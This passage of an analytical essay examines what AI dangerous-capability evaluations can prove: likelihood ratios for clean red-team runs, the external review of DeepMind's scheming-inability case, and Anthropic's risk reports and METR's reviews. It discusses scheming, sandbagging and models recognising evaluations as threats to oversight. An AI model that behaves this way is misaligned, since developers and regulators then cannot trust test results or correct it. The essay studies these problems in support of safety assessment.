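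He suggested deciding in advance what evidence would justify drastic action and designing tests that could supply it. As a hypothetical gold standard, he proposed a randomised trial in which amateurs try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would have $50,000, about three months and access to a secure laboratory equipped like a home workshop. A clear success for the AI group would be hard to dismiss. A failure would also be more informative than a failed written test, though it would apply only to that model, those participants and that length of time.

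Righetti assumed that somebody must prove a model dangerous before a company will accept large costs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that others would instead require developers to give positive evidence of safety. Who bears the burden of proof matters more than any dispute about the tests, because an ambiguous result allows development to continue if critics must prove danger but stops it if developers must prove safety.

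### How much evidence a clean run contains

A null result may be evidence even though it is not proof, and the amount of evidence can be calculated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates it for a test in which a model receives many harmful requests and never gives a harmful answer. Kaur's example has 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set.

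Suppose an evaluator thinks the model's rate of harmful answers to such requests is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. At the higher rate, the chance of 520 clean answers is 0.999 to the power of 520, or about 59%. At the lower rate it is about 77%. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, by which the evaluator should multiply the odds of the higher rate. The odds fall from 1 to 0.77, so the clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 0.77/1.77, or about 44%.

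The same run is far more informative about commoner harms:

| Harm rates compared | Chance of a clean run at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

An evaluator needs 458 clean answers to cut the odds tenfold in the first case, 4,602 in the second and about 46,000 in the third. Kaur concludes that existing public tests can be adequate for common harms but are far too small for rare ones. If an evaluator were limited to 100,000 trials, a clean run could not halve the odds for harm rates below roughly 1 in 70,000. For those rates, evaluators would need a more sensitive test or a different kind of evidence.

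After 520 answers with none harmful, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on requests like these is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This upper bound does not contradict Barnett and Thiergart, because it applies to how often a model gives harmful answers under one procedure, not to what the model is able to do. The bound is also not necessarily low, since a rate of 0.57% would produce 5,700 harmful answers in a million such requests.

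All these figures require independent trials, meaning that once the harm rate is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Real test sets often contain many rewordings of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the 520 requests came in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. The probability of the 1% rate would then fall to roughly 20% instead of 7%. The error can be much larger with human testers, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has carried out only one trial.

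Showing that a model cannot give a harmful answer is different from showing that it rarely does. To show inability, an evaluator must distinguish a model that cannot give the answer under any elicitation from one that could with some prompt, tool or training that nobody has tried. Both models will usually pass the test, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however many ordinary requests the evaluator adds. A single harmful answer that others can reproduce, however, is almost conclusive evidence that the model is able to give one.

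Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones would help with narrower claims. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model had a 50% probability of being dangerous, one failed campaign would reduce that to 10%. Developers could estimate the success rate against dangerous models by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur found that almost no company reports this rate, and without it a reader cannot tell how strong the evidence from a null result is. This is a practical answer to the claim that null results are weak evidence, because their strength varies and testers can measure part of it. But the measurement will be misleading if the model under test recognises the evaluation and the reference model does not.

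Mahran proved in October 2026 that running more trials does not help testers detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. The theorem applies only to a model that stays fixed, so it leaves open whether testers could expose the imitation by fine-tuning the model or adding noise to its weights.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (June 2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, says that tests cannot yet rule out that a system has a given harmful capability, and treats this as work still to be done.

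## What happened when companies relied on evaluations, 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had to act on test results before researchers had settled what those results could show. Both companies published their reasoning, and outsiders reviewed some of it, so readers can compare Barnett and Thiergart's claims with what the companies did.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Safety buffers depend on capabilities rising gradually. Google DeepMind researchers stated this assumption in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they expected no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power grew gradually. The company relied on such a buffer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of its leading models that year. If a model stayed below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumed, without testing them, that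 any models it developed before the next regular test would stay below the dangerous level too.

Its researchers also made a more ambitious argument about misalignment. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues considered scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way, from two premises:

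1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Phuong and colleagues supported the second premise with five tests of whether a model could reason its way around oversight and eleven of whether it could reason about itself and its surroundings. None of the leading models they tested reached a level they found concerning on either set. They supported the first premise mostly by analogy with human staff. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees.

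This is an inability argument, so it requires an upper bound on at least one of the two abilities. Barnett and Thiergart had argued that behavioural tests could not establish such a bound.

### The review of April 2026

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), they praised the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. They judged it by Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method under which a case succeeds only if no remaining credible doubt could change its conclusion.

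The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. Moving from the first claim to the second requires the unstated inference that Barnett and Thiergart described in *Declare and Justify*. The reviewers, who assess safety cases, looked for evidence to support that inference and found little.

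The reviewers gave several reasons. Nobody had shown that the model was not sandbagging. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped, so five results carried less information than five independent ones would have. It was also unclear whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included any tools and memory it might have when deployed. The reviewers tried to express the strength of the evidence as likelihood ratios, as Kaur later did for red-team tests, but did not report figures in their main findings because the inputs were too subjective.

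Their broadest objection drew on older industries, where makers of aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices never rely on product tests alone but must also show that their organisation and procedures are sound. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that behavioural tests of a system whose inner workings are opaque cannot by themselves justify a decision where failure could be severe. This conclusion agrees with Barnett and Thiergart's but rests on different grounds, since it would apply even to an opaque system with no tendency to deceive.

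The reviewers also cited two accidents against the first premise. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty code it had installed sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both accidents happened without stealth, because someone had access to a sensitive system and ordinary controls failed. If an employee can do such damage by mistake, a misaligned model with the same access might do it deliberately without being exceptionally stealthy.

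How damaging this is depends on what counts as severe harm, which Phuong and colleagues had not defined. The reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Of the two accidents, only CrowdStrike's meets it. Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as harm significant to humanity as a whole, and it could reasonably reply that neither accident was on that scale. The examples still show that the premise needs more support than an analogy. Better tests could not provide that support, because they measure what the model can do and the premise concerns what an attacker would need.

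The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they held it to the stricter standard. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They also pointed out that any such argument is likely to expire, because developers want models to have situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, which make products more useful. They asked for a statement of what behaviour would show that the argument no longer held.

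### Anthropic acts without a clear result

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and tighter security for the model's weights.

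The decision put the burden of proof where Barnett and Thiergart wanted it, because Anthropic did not treat the lack of a positive result as permission to carry on as before. It still released the model, with added safeguards. The company later described the cost of these safeguards as reasonable but warned that this might not hold at higher levels. It cited an assessment by RAND, a research institute, that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is not currently possible.

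In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy, explaining that the thresholds it had set in advance had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. It said models had clearly come close to some of them, but the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers" about whether they had crossed them.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show convincingly from those tests that the risk was high either. Righetti had predicted this stalemate in 2024 and proposed a laboratory trial to resolve it. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people carry out physical experiments, but the results were still ambiguous. The work also took so long that more powerful models were available by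 the time it ended.

Barnett and Thiergart had concentrated on null results and treated positive ones as comparatively firm. Anthropic's experience supports their warning against making test results the main trigger for action, but it also shows that positive results can be hard to interpret. The company's thresholds referred to real-world harm, and it could not tell from high test scores whether its models had reached them. Anthropic could still protect its own models despite this ambiguity. But it had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade competitors and governments to act, and by its own account the ambiguous results made a weak case for that.

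A political climate hostile to regulation also contributed to the change, as did requirements at the higher levels that a company would find very hard to meet alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Critics saw the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop if it could not give adequate assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Barnett and Thiergart had expected companies to cite the immaturity of the science as a reason not to halt, and Anthropic gave it as one of its reasons for revising the policy.

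The evidence on biological risk may have become clearer by October 2026. In the same exchange, Amodei wrote, without giving figures, that Anthropic had very strong biological safeguards because it had seen concerning results in trials of how much its models helped people, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons.

### From thresholds to risk reports

Under the 2026 policy, evaluations became one part of a wider argument. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that covers its models' capabilities, how they could cause harm, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a copy with few or no redactions. The company had tried the format in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models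 to be very low but not fully negligible. METR also reviewed that report.

In May, METR (2026) rejected the evidence in Anthropic's February report but accepted its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it automated the work completely.

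On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Both are null results, but the lack of public reports is still informative because many users had commercial reasons to get such work out of the model. Ordinary use is much less likely to reveal abilities that a model would use covertly, since few users are looking for them.

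### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's second report followed in August 2026. On misalignment, Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

METR published its review of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The researchers' best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public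 version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

The reviewers' main reason requires an upper bound on the models' abilities, because a misaligned model is safe for lack of ability only if it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Their conclusion therefore depends on the models having no important undiscovered abilities. In its list of limitations, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought.

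METR judged the risk "probably low", which does not require the certainty that Barnett and Thiergart said tests could not give. Models had failed many tests and been used for months without a catastrophe, and that evidence can support such a judgement. It is unclear how long the judgement will hold, because each more capable model weakens the argument that models are unable to cause a catastrophe, and METR thought the evidence on alignment was not yet good enough to replace that argument.

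### A warning threshold for automated research

Two weeks later, METR reviewed the same report's section on AI research done by AI, this time with extensive internal data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

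In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, describes the two conditions under which Anthropic's current policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or be expected to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to extra computing power, for example. Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

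*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of two falls in the middle of that range, so the data can show little more than that crossing it is "plausible". METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, also with wide uncertainty. Anthropic had the same problem with biology, though the quantity in question was quite different.

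Outsiders cannot easily check the judgement. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. The redactions show how hard this is when the evidence concerns a company's most valuable methods.

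Barnett and Thiergart wrote that a positive result marks the latest point at which someone must act. In this case, the public learned that a threshold may have been crossed nearly four months after the date of the models concerned. The warning could still have worked, because an early threshold is meant to give notice while the danger is low, and METR judged that it was. Whether enough time remains depends on the speed of progress, which had just doubled.

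The measurements are also becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to separate them. METR reported the same trend across public models in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A saturated test still gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but it cannot support a claim about the upper limit.

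### A forecast that was seven months out

Hacking is one of the few areas where forecasts can be checked. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

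A developer that had scheduled its safeguards by the trend would have expected this level of ability around November. That is a large error for a policy that relies on forecasts between tests, and it counts against relying confidently on safety buffers. Earlier models could already exploit some flaws, so the error is not evidence of the more serious failure Barnett and Thiergart described, in which an ability arrives without a precursor. Anthropic also noticed the jump in the finished model and limited access to it. Testing after training made up for the poor forecast, as Barnett and Thiergart had said it could when the danger is misuse and nobody has stolen the weights.

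### Models that recognise tests

That remedy is less reliable for misalignment, because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. In March, this was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR argued that the model's awareness of being evaluated might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

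A model that says it may be in a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. But if it suspects a test in nearly every trial, testers have few trials without that suspicion for comparison, and they can learn little from its good behaviour about what it would do if it believed the stakes were real.

### What the law now requires

Legislators have made parts of the companies' voluntary practice mandatory. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the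 results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law does not prescribe tests or set the thresholds, and it does not require developers to prove that a dangerous capability is absent.

The European Union's AI Act requires more: developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to elicit capabilities thoroughly enough to minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and generally to involve independent evaluators. They must define in advance what level of risk is acceptable and add a safety margin, whose size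 they propose, to allow for inadequate elicitation and later gains in capability. If the risk is unacceptable, they must take measures such as restricting the model or withholding it from the market.
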